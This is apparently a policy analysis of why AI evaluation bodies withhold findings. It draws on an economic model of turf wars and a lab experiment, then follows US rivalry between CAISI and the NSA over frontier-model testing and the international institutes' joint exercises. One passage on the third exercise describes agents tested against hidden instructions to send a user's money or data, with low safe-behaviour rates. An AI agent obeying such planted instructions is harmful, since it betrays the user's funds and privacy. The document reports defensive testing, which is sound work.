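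Herrera and colleagues published the final version of their article in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2017. Their model has two players. One of them, the originator, controls a project and makes the first move by choosing one of three options:

- keep the project, so that the partner cannot work on it
- share it, so that both may work
- refer it, so that only the partner may work.

Whoever has jurisdiction then decides whether to work. Working lowers that player's payoff by k and produces an output equal to the player's productivity, a number between 0 and 1 that both players know. A player who doesn't work produces nothing.

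Total output is x, the sum of the originator's output x₁ and the partner's output x₂. Each player receives m × x, whoever did the work. A further prize worth β × x goes to only one of them. For two AI evaluators, m would reflect how much each cares about catching dangerous models, and β the credit for doing so.

An originator who keeps the project and works wins the prize for certain and receives (m + β)x₁ − k. If the originator shares and both work, the prize grows because output grows, but the partner may win it. The originator's chance of winning is

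p = (x₁ − x₂ + 1) / 2,

and the expected payoff is (m + βp)(x₁ + x₂) − k. Two equally productive players have an even chance. A turf war occurs when the originator keeps the project even though sharing it would leave the two better off in total.

In the model, when the partner is highly productive, turf wars arise if the originator is good enough to produce something valuable alone but would probably lose the prize to the partner. A weak originator shares because it could achieve little alone. A very strong originator also shares, because the partner's work makes the prize larger and the originator has a good chance of winning it.

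Collaboration can also rise and then fall as the prize grows. If the prize is too small, the players may not work. A larger prize leads both to work and gives the originator a reason to bring in an able partner, but a very large one leads the originator to keep the project to itself. Some competition for credit can therefore increase collaboration.

Herrera and colleagues also tested whether these results hold under different assumptions. In one version, players don't know each other's productivity, which is probably closer to the position of two AI evaluators. Very large prizes again discourage sharing, but now the less productive originators are the ones who refuse. In another version, the prize has a fixed size, like a post or a slice of a fixed budget. Turf wars then start at lower productivity, because an originator can secure a valuable prize with modest work. If the players' skills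 complement each other, productive originators become more willing to share. A body with expertise in hacking might therefore work more easily with one that knows about pathogens than with another group of hacking experts.

The model concerns permission to work on a project, which is not quite the same as sharing a finding. It fits best when one evaluator has early access to an AI model and can decide whether to bring in another. An evaluator that shares a finished result gives up more than one that shares access, because the recipient can use the result without doing the original work.

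### The laboratory experiment

Herrera and colleagues tested the model at Columbia University in autumn 2013 with 192 volunteers, in 24 groups of eight. Each volunteer played 60 rounds, each time with a new, randomly chosen partner from the group and a randomly assigned role. Players could not identify their partners, so they could not reward or punish anyone for earlier rounds. At the end, one random round determined each person's pay, which averaged $23.32.

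The partner's productivity was always 0.95, while the originator's was 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95. The prize made up 15, 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the total reward, which the experimenters kept constant, so a larger prize meant a smaller common benefit. They divided the prize between the players in proportion to their chances of winning it, which reduced the role of luck.

By the formula, an originator with a productivity of 0.75 should stop sharing the project once the prize is a large enough share of the total. In the experiment, a player who worked gave up 220 points. At a prize share of 80 per cent, the originator could expect about 51 points from sharing and 37 from keeping the project, if both players worked. At 95 per cent, sharing brought 42 points and keeping 58. The two players together would have earned 206 points if the originator shared the project and 65 if the originator kept it. With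 these productivities, keeping the project becomes the originator's better choice when the prize reaches about 87 per cent of the total.

The volunteers behaved much as predicted. Originators with a productivity of 0.75 kept the project in at most 8 per cent of rounds when the prize share was 80 per cent or less, but in 84 per cent when it was 95 per cent. Weaker and stronger originators kept it at most 9 per cent of the time, whatever the prize. In the turf-war rounds, pairs earned on average 31 per cent of the highest joint payoff possible in the experiment, compared with 89 per cent in rounds where the model predicted that both would work.

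The experiment is good evidence that competition for credit can cause withholding, because the volunteers' behaviour changed when the experimenters changed the reward. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens among evaluators. The volunteers switched to withholding only when nearly all of the reward depended on winning, and few evaluators can care so little about the common result. The fixed-prize version suggests that the threshold could be lower for bodies that compete over a post or a budget, but the volunteers did not play that version.

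The volunteers, probably mostly students, also lacked some reasons a professional might have to share. The instructions used neutral words, and nobody's safety was at stake. Even so, the originator gave the partner a chance to work in about one in six of the turf-war rounds. Players also sometimes worked when it cost them money, especially when their work would produce a lot. Goodwill evidently had some effect, but it did not prevent most turf wars when the financial incentive favored them. Evaluators who have spent years on a danger might resist that incentive for longer, though they also have careers at stake.

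### Repeated dealings

Real evaluators deal with each other repeatedly, so a body that shares today may get something back. Herrera and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Jeremy Stein in which two competitors take turns having ideas. Each reveals its idea if it expects the other to improve on it and pass the result back. This exchange is easiest to sustain when both are skilled and their ideas complement each other, and it can also work between commercial competitors.

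In the original invented example, sharing leaves the finder 1.5 worse off than keeping quiet. Suppose the credit it loses goes to the recipient, who also values the extra safety at 2, so the recipient gains 5. If the recipient might later return a similar favour, but only if the finder shares first, sharing leaves the finder better off once the chance of a return is above 30 per cent. Repeated dealings can therefore quite easily make sharing worthwhile for two bodies that both make useful discoveries.

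An evaluator that shares information is less likely to get any back if it has much better access to models than the other body, which will then have little to offer. The same is true if the other body can hide what it has. A partner can't punish withholding that it doesn't know about, and two evaluators may take months to discover that both had found the same weakness. A director who expects to leave soon, or who expects the government to reassign the work, has less reason to build goodwill. The organisations that Herrera and colleagues describe had dealt with one another repeatedly and still failed to cooperate.

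### Incentives inside an agency

An evaluation body's staff may have their own reasons to withhold information. In *Intelligence Failures*, Garicano and Posner (2005) used organisational economics to analyse why American intelligence agencies did not prevent the September 11 attacks and why they wrongly believed that Iraq had kept weapons of mass destruction. Herrera and colleagues cite them for the view that turf wars are a kind of "influence activity", economists' term for effort people spend on swaying a superior's decisions in their own favour.

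Influence activity can distort a report even when its author shares it. Sales gives the example of analysts who want their items in the President's daily brief. The items with the most gripping headlines get in, so they tend to overstate tentative conclusions and leave out contrary evidence. An AI evaluator could similarly send a colleague an alarming score without mentioning that it came from the most favourable of several attempts.

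Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, give a related example from the FBI. Field agents can pursue leads in their own cases or work with others to look for broad patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. Superiors can measure and reward solved cases more easily than contributions to joint work, so agents put their effort into their own cases. Garicano and Rayo argue that the FBI's decentralised structure made it good at fighting crime but was crucial to its failure before September 11. However, they present their examples as parables and do not claim that they prove causation.

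The FBI agent may have no rival. A tester whose pay depends on finished evaluations has the same reason not to spend a week explaining a technique to another body. This belongs under effort in the condition for sharing. Fear can also keep staff quiet. Sales quotes an FBI supervisor who warned in the 1990s that sharing information could be a "career stopper". Employees may be punished for sharing too much but usually escape notice if they share too little.

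A superior could change this by punishing bodies that withhold findings. In the original example, the expected punishment would have to exceed 1.5. If the superior discovers one hidden finding in ten, the penalty for each must exceed 15, almost twice the credit the finding would bring. If the superior discovers half of them, a penalty just above 3 is enough. A superior with good access to the bodies' records can therefore use far milder penalties.

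The Director of Central Intelligence nominally led American intelligence for decades, but The American Interest's *Making Intelligence Reform Work* (2009) explains that the director lacked sufficient authority over the agencies outside the CIA, especially over their budgets. After September 11, Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the agencies. In 2005, President Bush also told agencies to hold staff accountable for sharing terrorism information, including in their annual performance reviews. But in 2009, the Director of National Intelligence's own inspector general found that agencies protected their turf and faced "few, if any, consequences for failure to collaborate".

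Rivals may withhold information from one another even when the same superior has full control of their money. When PepsiCo owned Pizza Hut, Taco Bell and KFC, the three chains competed with one another and reported to the same chief executive. Their managers rarely communicated because they feared giving away trade secrets, and Herrera and colleagues cite an estimate that the lack of coordination cost the company $100 million a year. A superior may also prefer not to know some things. Garicano and Rayo describe subordinates who keep compromising information from their boss to protect the boss from the consequences of having it.

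Superiors could end the contest by giving evaluators no credit for discoveries, but evaluators might then put less effort into making them. Migrow and Squintani (2023) study this problem in companies whose divisions can both look for information and share it. They compare rewards for a division's own results, joint bonuses, and tournaments between divisions.

### How far the comparison with spies goes

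Sales's case that agencies withhold information out of self-interest rests partly on what happened after September 11. Congress and the President removed several legal barriers between agencies, including most of the "wall" that had kept the FBI's intelligence officers from talking to criminal investigators. Many observers still thought that sharing was making no progress. Sales infers that the legal barriers had hidden the agencies' lack of motivation to share, and that even the wall had suited the intelligence officers, because it kept the investigators from using their information or interfering in their operations.

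That is a reasonable inference, but rivalry may not be the whole explanation. Rules on classification and originator control remained in force, and the culture of caution that Sales describes would slow sharing even without competitors. Richard Posner, the judge who wrote the 2005 article with Garicano, was divided. In a book published the same year, he wrote that intelligence services hoard information because "information is power". According to Sales, the same book argued that the 9/11 Commission's report had identified no current obstacle to the flow of information about Islamist terrorism.

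Officials find it hard to judge the value of AI evaluators' work, as they do with intelligence agencies. A warning that leads a developer to fix a model may leave no visible result. Rewards also come late, through next year's budget or access to the next model, so evaluators have reason to guard their reputations. Young evaluators with small budgets may feel this pressure more strongly than an agency that has existed since the 1940s.

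In other ways, evaluators have less reason than intelligence agencies to withhold findings. Another team can often repeat a test on the same model, which makes a finding easier to check than a report from a single spy. Evaluators can also share public credit, since a system card can name two institutes for the same discovery, whereas agencies compete for limited space in the President's daily brief. An evaluator gives up less by sharing when public recognition matters more than one official's attention.

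The comparison is closest for bodies that serve the same government, such as CAISI and the NSA. The contest for influence that Sales describes hardly applies to CAISI and UK AISI, because they are trying to persuade different governments.

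## How US agencies came to compete over model testing

CAISI and the NSA test models for the same danger and serve the same President, so rivalry between evaluators should be easiest to find between these two agencies. The public record runs from October 2024, when a presidential memorandum divided the work among agencies, to November 2026, when the Associated Press reported that CAISI's officials had been asked to answer informally to the White House.

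### The division of labour in 2024

President Biden issued the memorandum on 24 October 2024. According to AGORA's archive copy, *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), CAISI, then still the AI Safety Institute, was to be the government's main contact for developers that wanted their models tested. It would lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that might act dangerously on their own. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks. The NSA had 120 days to develop fast classified tests of how much a model could help an attacker break into computers.

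Two agencies would therefore test models for hacking ability, one with unclassified methods and the other with classified ones. The NSA had this task on paper more than a year and a half before the June 2026 executive order gave it a central role in model testing.

The memorandum also required any agency that ran or paid for safety tests to send the results to the institute within 30 days of finishing, as far as the rules on classified and controlled information allowed. The institute had to report the risks it found to the developer and the President's national security adviser, but to other agencies only "as appropriate". If another agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute, rather than that agency, would normally tell the developer.

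These rules favoured the institute. An NSA team that discovered a dangerous ability would have had to hand over the finding within a month and then let another agency report it. A competitive director might have delayed, and would have had a lawful excuse, because the NSA's tests were classified and the duty to share was subject to classification rules. The clause set no penalty for ignoring it.

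The institute had to report to the President at least once a year, starting in July 2025, summarising the findings of tests that it had run or that others had shared with it. These reports were the one way to check whether agencies complied, since they would show how much the other agencies had passed on, but none appears to be public.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce on 20 November 2024 to put the memorandum into practice. The name stands for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members:

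- the Defense Department, including the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, which fund and conduct medical research.

The institute chaired the taskforce. Members were to develop test methods and assess risks together, and to hold red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

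Joint tests partly prevent withholding, because agencies that produce a finding together already share it. They also make it harder for one agency to claim all the credit. But NIST has not said how many tests the members ran together, or whether they also shared what they had found separately. The NSA could have taken part in every joint test and still withheld its best findings.

### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

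The Trump administration at first left CAISI to lead model testing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to lead assessments of models that bear on national security. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements, so CAISI now had early access to the models of all five leading US developers.

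In the announcement, NIST repeated the role that the 2024 memorandum had given the centre, describing CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems. NIST also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. An agency taking over this work would have had to replace both CAISI's experience and its relationships with developers.

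But the White House was already considering a mandatory review of new models, according to reports from the day before CAISI's announcement, cited by Tom's Hardware. Those reports said Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the idea. White House officials then told CAISI to take its announcement down while they finished the executive order, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

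Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the text without explanation. NIST had also sent the text out as an e-mail bulletin, so removing it concealed little. Officials may have wanted to avoid publicizing one policy while preparing another, or they may have objected to CAISI's claim to be the main contact for developers.

### What the executive order changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, set a 60-day deadline for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and for a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access.

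The Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA share responsibility for both. They must consult the President's science adviser, the White House chief of staff (through National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross) and the Commerce Secretary (through the director of NIST). The order does not mention CAISI, which can take part only through its parent agency, NIST. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* lists NIST among the agencies that build the benchmark, but the order only requires the three departments to consult it.

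In the next step, the NSA's director decides when a model is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting Cairncross, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. NIST has no named role in this step. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before offering it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days.

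Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers can decline to hand over a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's judgement. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the label depends on "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". His complaint applies best to models already on sale, because the NSA still needs the developer to provide an unreleased model for testing.

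| Question | Memorandum of October 2024 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the developers' main contact? | The institute, now CAISI | No agency named |
| Who runs unclassified hacking tests? | The institute | Not addressed |
| Who runs classified hacking tests? | The NSA, in coordination with the institute | The Treasury, NSA and CISA build the benchmark and consult NIST |
| Who decides that a model needs special treatment? | No single official | The NSA's director |
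| Who must receive the results? | The institute, within 30 days | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |

The order does not forbid the NSA from sharing its results with CAISI, and officials might do so while consulting NIST. It also leaves other agencies' legal powers unchanged, so CAISI could continue to test models under its own agreements. According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought the order duplicated CAISI's work. They had a point, because the order gave the NSA and its partners a similar task without relieving CAISI of its own.

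The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the order also relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. Agencies have most reason to fight over jurisdiction when budgets are tight and the division of tasks is vague.

The order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for flaws in ordinary software and the distribution of fixes. An evaluator that finds a dangerous ability in an AI model has no obvious reason to report it there, and the order does not require the Treasury to consult the Commerce Department.

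### Memorandum 11 and the end of the duty to share

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on the government's own use of AI for national security. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" Biden's 2024 memorandum. That ended the duty to send test results to CAISI within 30 days, and the new text contains no equivalent.

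Memorandum 11 provides for sharing among security agencies. The Director of National Intelligence, the NSA director and the Secretaries of War and Energy had 120 days to start exchanging AI data and models for shared tasks. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence also had to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI systems, which the President's science adviser and Cairncross would review before any publication. Agencies that deal with AI companies must coordinate "when practicable". The memorandum is addressed to 15 officials, none from the Commerce Department.

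The administration may have dropped the duty to share because it wanted to clear away its predecessor's rules, without giving any thought to CAISI. The Journal noted that a section on AI threats names security officials and leaves the centre out, which could suggest a move against CAISI. However, most of Memorandum 11 concerns the models that soldiers and intelligence officers will use themselves, and the 2024 memorandum had already excluded the institute from judging those. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a shift from careful governance to fast adoption.

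A classified annex was due by 3 September and may contain rules on sharing. Without such rules, CAISI's access to the results of classified tests depends on the NSA's goodwill, the TRAINS Taskforce or an instruction from the White House.

### What the August deadline produced

The administration met its 1 August deadline, according to a White House official in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. But the framework may not have been quite finished. In *Fortune*, Forlini (2026) reported that companies went to Washington on 4 August to review the "current draft", which the White House had no plans to publish. Only companies that might take part would see the details.

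Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) described voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. The meeting came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

That same week, the White House told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). CAISI can still test such models, as it did with GLM-5.2, so the new programme does not compete with it in that area. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also continued to expand its testing. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported in July that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas.

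Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it requires, allows or forbids the NSA to send results to CAISI. Axios reported that the framework was supposed to set terms for confidentiality and nondisclosure. If a developer gives the NSA a model on condition that only certain agencies learn the results, the NSA might be legally required to withhold them from CAISI, even if the two agencies were on good terms.

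By September, the NSA had taken what Defense One (2026) called a leading role in the administration's AI policy. It wanted to test developers' models, but *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) reports that its talks with developers were also meant to speed up its own purchases of AI. A spy agency may be able to use a model's hacking skills itself, so the NSA could want to withhold a finding for operational reasons even if it had no competitor.

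### The halt to CAISI's public reports

The June 2026 halt came about a week after the order. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had both wanted security to count for more in model evaluation. OpenAI spoke to officials about preserving CAISI's power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would delay new models.

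No law or contract required CAISI to publish. The Congressional Research Service notes that the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about tests. CAISI published by choice and with its superiors' permission, so a few officials could stop it.

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston rejected the idea of a power struggle, telling the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" and that the entire administration was working closely together. Parts of the record support her, since the order requires consultation across departments and CAISI kept testing models and coordinating with other agencies during the halt. She did not explain in her statement why coordination required CAISI to stop publishing.

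Senator Ted Budd's office released a letter dated 26 June in which he raised the reported halt with Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why the reports had suddenly stopped. The news agency did not name the members involved or report any answer.

### Why a public halt affects other evaluators

As a civilian body, CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers, so any evaluator could read its published reports without needing permission. Analysts told the Journal that this sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

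Once publication stops, CAISI has to send each finding separately. Other US agencies can still ask for findings through the TRAINS Taskforce, and UK AISI has a memorandum of understanding with CAISI about sharing research and tests, according to Transformer. University teams and small private evaluators usually have no such arrangement, and might need a contract, a security clearance or the developer's consent to see any findings.

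Evaluators who don't see each other's reports also lose the chance to learn what to ask about. If CAISI reports that a model did unusually well on a certain kind of attack, a foreign institute can try the same attack on another model. Without the report, the institute may never know that CAISI studied the question. It also cannot compare its settings and prompts with CAISI's, so neither will find out if their scores differ.

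The halt might also weaken CAISI's motive to share. In the invented example from the previous section, a body that waited until its report was out lost credit worth only 0.5 by sharing, instead of 3, so it shared after two months. If it is not allowed to publish, the loss may stay at 3. Sharing after two months would then yield 8 − 3 − 0.5 + 1.2 = 5.7, compared with 8 for keeping the finding, so the body would never share.

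How much CAISI loses by sharing a discovery with the NSA depends on who gives credit for it. If CAISI has already sent its report to the White House, officials there know who made the discovery, and CAISI loses little by sharing it. But CAISI then relies on a few officials to remember its work. Public reports gave it another audience, including developers, researchers and Congress. Without them, CAISI is more like an intelligence agency competing for space in the President's daily brief.

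### Changes of director

CAISI went through two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted four days in April before the White House had him removed. He had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. A month earlier, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk because it would not loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

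His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. This turnover could make information sharing harder, because directors who stay for a few days or months have no time to build up the favours that repeated cooperation depends on. It is not evidence that the NSA or any other agency wanted to weaken CAISI. In Burns's case, the reported motive was hostility to a company.

The decision to restrict Mythos and Fable also came during Fall's short term, and CAISI's tests had little influence on it. Transformer describes a "war of influence" over the decision, but those involved were mostly individuals with access to the President, including Sacks, Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while an official at the National Economic Council pushed for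 terms friendlier to industry. Better relations between CAISI and the NSA would not have settled this dispute, which was about policy.

### The Super Intelligence Force and CAISI's reporting line

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* gives its leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads it
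- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office.

They report to Trump and Wiles. Neither Cairncross nor anyone from the Commerce Department is on the list.

Trump said the Super Intelligence Force will coordinate the government's engagement with AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. That overlaps with CAISI's role as the companies' main point of contact. Clayton oversees the intelligence community, including the NSA, so he may be able to get the NSA to share its results. It is unclear from the announcement whether the force has any power over the agencies' budgets or can demand their test results. Without such powers, it could have the same trouble as the earlier Directors of Central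 Intelligence.

In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. A closer tie to the White House is plausible, since earlier reports had said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Kratsios to manage the centre jointly. However, AP did not identify the office or say what it can decide.

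Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the arrangement could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, and both outcomes are possible. If one White House office oversees CAISI and also advises the NSA on its decisions, it could order the two to exchange findings and could also bar both from sharing them with anyone else.

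### The case for security agencies in the lead

There are good reasons to give the NSA a large role in testing for hacking ability. It knows how hostile states break into networks, and much of that knowledge is classified. A test that uses real methods and realistic targets may show more than a test made from public exercises, and developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen. The matter was also urgent, since Mythos had identified thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware.

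Early access to a model gives the agencies time to repair government systems before attackers can use it. The Congressional Research Service says a review before release could help the agencies find vulnerabilities and routes to misuse sooner. Machine Brief's *White House's AI Plan*, a secondhand summary of press coverage, reports that Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" to deny intelligence agencies early access. Himes also wanted the Commerce Department to have a say.

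The same grounds can justify secrecy, since a public report on the best hacking model would also interest attackers. But this argument is weaker for other subjects, because the classified benchmark covers only cyber abilities and CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks. A halt that covered all its model assessments was therefore broader than the benchmark could justify. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 suggests that the agency could have left dangerous details out of its reports and continued to publish the rest.

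The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems makes those systems a target. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security overshadows AI's risks to privacy, civil rights and consumers.

### Whether the agencies kept findings from each other

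The evidence for a contest over control is fairly strong. The order moved an important decision to the NSA's director, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials were upset at Cairncross's growing influence. Transformer still described "jostling for control" in July. But the contest was not simply between the Commerce Department and the NSA. Lutnick, who runs the Commerce Department, reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage its testing centre, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to protect the centre's independence.

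CAISI's public silence is also well documented, though the GLM-5.2 assessment shows it was not total. This silence is poor evidence of rivalry between evaluators, because CAISI's superiors ordered it to stop publishing, and the order kept the findings from everyone who relied on public reports, whether or not they competed with CAISI.

No public document or press account appears to identify a finding that either CAISI or the NSA kept from the other. The few available clues suggest that some information was shared. More than ten agencies had joined the TRAINS Taskforce by May, the Journal described CAISI as still coordinating with other agencies in June, and Transformer wrote that Fall had reportedly been briefed on the technical abilities of the restricted Anthropic model. This evidence is weak because agencies can coordinate their schedules without sharing results, and the taskforce figure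 dates from before the order.

There is no known evidence that either agency withheld information from the other, but a refusal to share could easily go unnoticed because the benchmark is classified and the framework is secret. Withholding is also plausible given the incentives in the rivalry account: the two agencies have overlapping tasks, the same superiors and no known duty to exchange results.

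An inspector could settle much of this by comparing dates. The NSA's files should show when each classified test since June finished and when CAISI and other agencies received the result. The Energy Department would be a useful comparison because it has staff with clearances and does not compete for the hacking tests. If its laboratories received results within days while equally cleared staff at CAISI waited months, rivalry would be a likely explanation, provided that no developer's terms excluded CAISI. The inspector could also check how long CAISI's findings took to reach the NSA.

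The questions Congress asked in August were about CAISI's public reports, according to the Associated Press. A full answer might explain the halt, but it would not show whether CAISI receives the NSA's results.

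## What national institutes share across borders

CAISI and UK AISI serve different governments, so if competition were the main obstacle to sharing, they should share more easily than CAISI and the NSA do. In 2024 and 2025, they and the rest of the international network exchanged a good deal, mostly methods and results on publicly available models. Sharing is harder for unreleased models. In September 2026, UK AISI did not get early access to at least one American model, and no other evaluator is known to have played a part in that decision.

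### The UK–US agreement and the first joint tests

On 1 April 2024, the UK and the US signed an agreement to work together on the science of AI safety. By the end of that year, their AI safety institutes had jointly tested models before their release, including OpenAI's o1.

A joint test before release is about the most that two governments' evaluators can share. Both need access to the model, and the developer must accept that both will see the results. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Lara Thurnherr puts such results in her "High Trust" tier, for information an institute withholds from the network but may share with a trusted ally.

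Other institutes did not have this relationship with the Americans. *Looking Ahead*, a 2025 Oxford policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, reports that the EU AI Office had until then dealt with the US institute mainly through "technical dialogues" and the network's first meeting. UK AISI had evaluated 16 models by March 2025, while the AI Office had not yet evaluated any and so had less to offer in return.

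### The network's joint exercises

The network has published the results of three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Subject | Led by | Others that ran models | Role of the US institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore | None recorded | Co-led and ran tests |
| Second, February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking ability | Singapore, Japan, UK | Australia | Gave input on the hacking analysis |
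| Third, July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking | Singapore, UK | Australia, EU AI Office, France, South Korea | None |

In the pilot, the three leading institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The US institute ran the test in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. According to the pilot's report, other members gave "input", but they are not named there.

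The main part of the second exercise concerned users who don't write in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and ways of tricking a model. Singapore's institute ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and staff at each institute then graded those in languages they knew. Japan and Australia also repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests to check whether differences in computing set-up affected the results.

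The human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes learned more from comparing the human graders with the automated one. The two disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. When they disagreed, the tested model had often opened with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, one user asked about running a DNA test on another man's hair, and the model mentioned legal concerns but explained what the test would need. The automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning, and the human grader rejected it. English was not among the six languages, so an institute that tested only in English would have had less reason to distrust the automated grader.

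Canada's graders also found prompts that did not work as tests in their country. One prompt, meant to catch copyright violations, concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were harmless, but the agent would come across a hidden instruction to send someone the user's money or data. One agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other in about 23 per cent. Both rates were lower than the rate for the worst category in the second exercise, though the models and tasks were different.

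Agents were also harder to grade. Automated graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. The institutes also had to settle some questions themselves, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name. Two evaluators can't compare their scores unless they answer that question the same way. France's institute noticed that the graders had to work out what kind of task each one was, which the testers already knew, and wrote simpler instructions.

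In the hacking part, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute ran two open models on 119 exercises from two public benchmarks. They agreed on a standard set-up, and each then changed some of the settings to see what difference it made. Three findings could help any evaluator plan its tests:

- Doubling the amount of text that a model could read and write during a task, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), hardly raised its success rate.
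- Ten attempts at each task gave little more certainty than five.
- A single attempt could mislead. On the easier benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts and failed them in others.

The first finding may not hold for stronger models, which could make better use of a larger allowance. Results from one kind of test also may not apply to another. South Korea's institute found that temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, made no clear difference to an agent's safety, but in the hacking tests a high temperature reduced one model's success.

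The US took no part in the third exercise, and the report doesn't give a reason. But all three institutes ran a version of Cybench, the harder of the two hacking benchmarks, that CAISI, the US body, had published. Published work can help foreign evaluators even when the two sides aren't cooperating, so the halt to CAISI's public reports also deprives them of some of this help.

These exercises are good evidence that institutes share when they risk little by it. The institutes used mostly public test questions, and no report mentions an unreleased model, so they had few secrets to protect. France went a little further in the second exercise and contributed a hacking benchmark it had developed internally. Even so, the institutes held something back from the public, since Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but don't say which earned which score.

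### Who designed the tests and who ran the models

Joint work can leave some participants dependent on others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a November 2026 study by Sumaya Nur Adan and colleagues, classified ten institutes by how much of the test design and model running each did in the three exercises. The US was absent from the third exercise, so there are 29 roles in total.

Singapore and the UK led and ran models in all three exercises. Australia ran models in two, while the US, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office each did so in one. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running any.

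For the third exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and helped to analyse the hacking tests. Of the four institutes that designed parts of that exercise without leading it, only Kenya's has no record of running a model. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own method. The automated graders generally did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice the graders' errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the graders.

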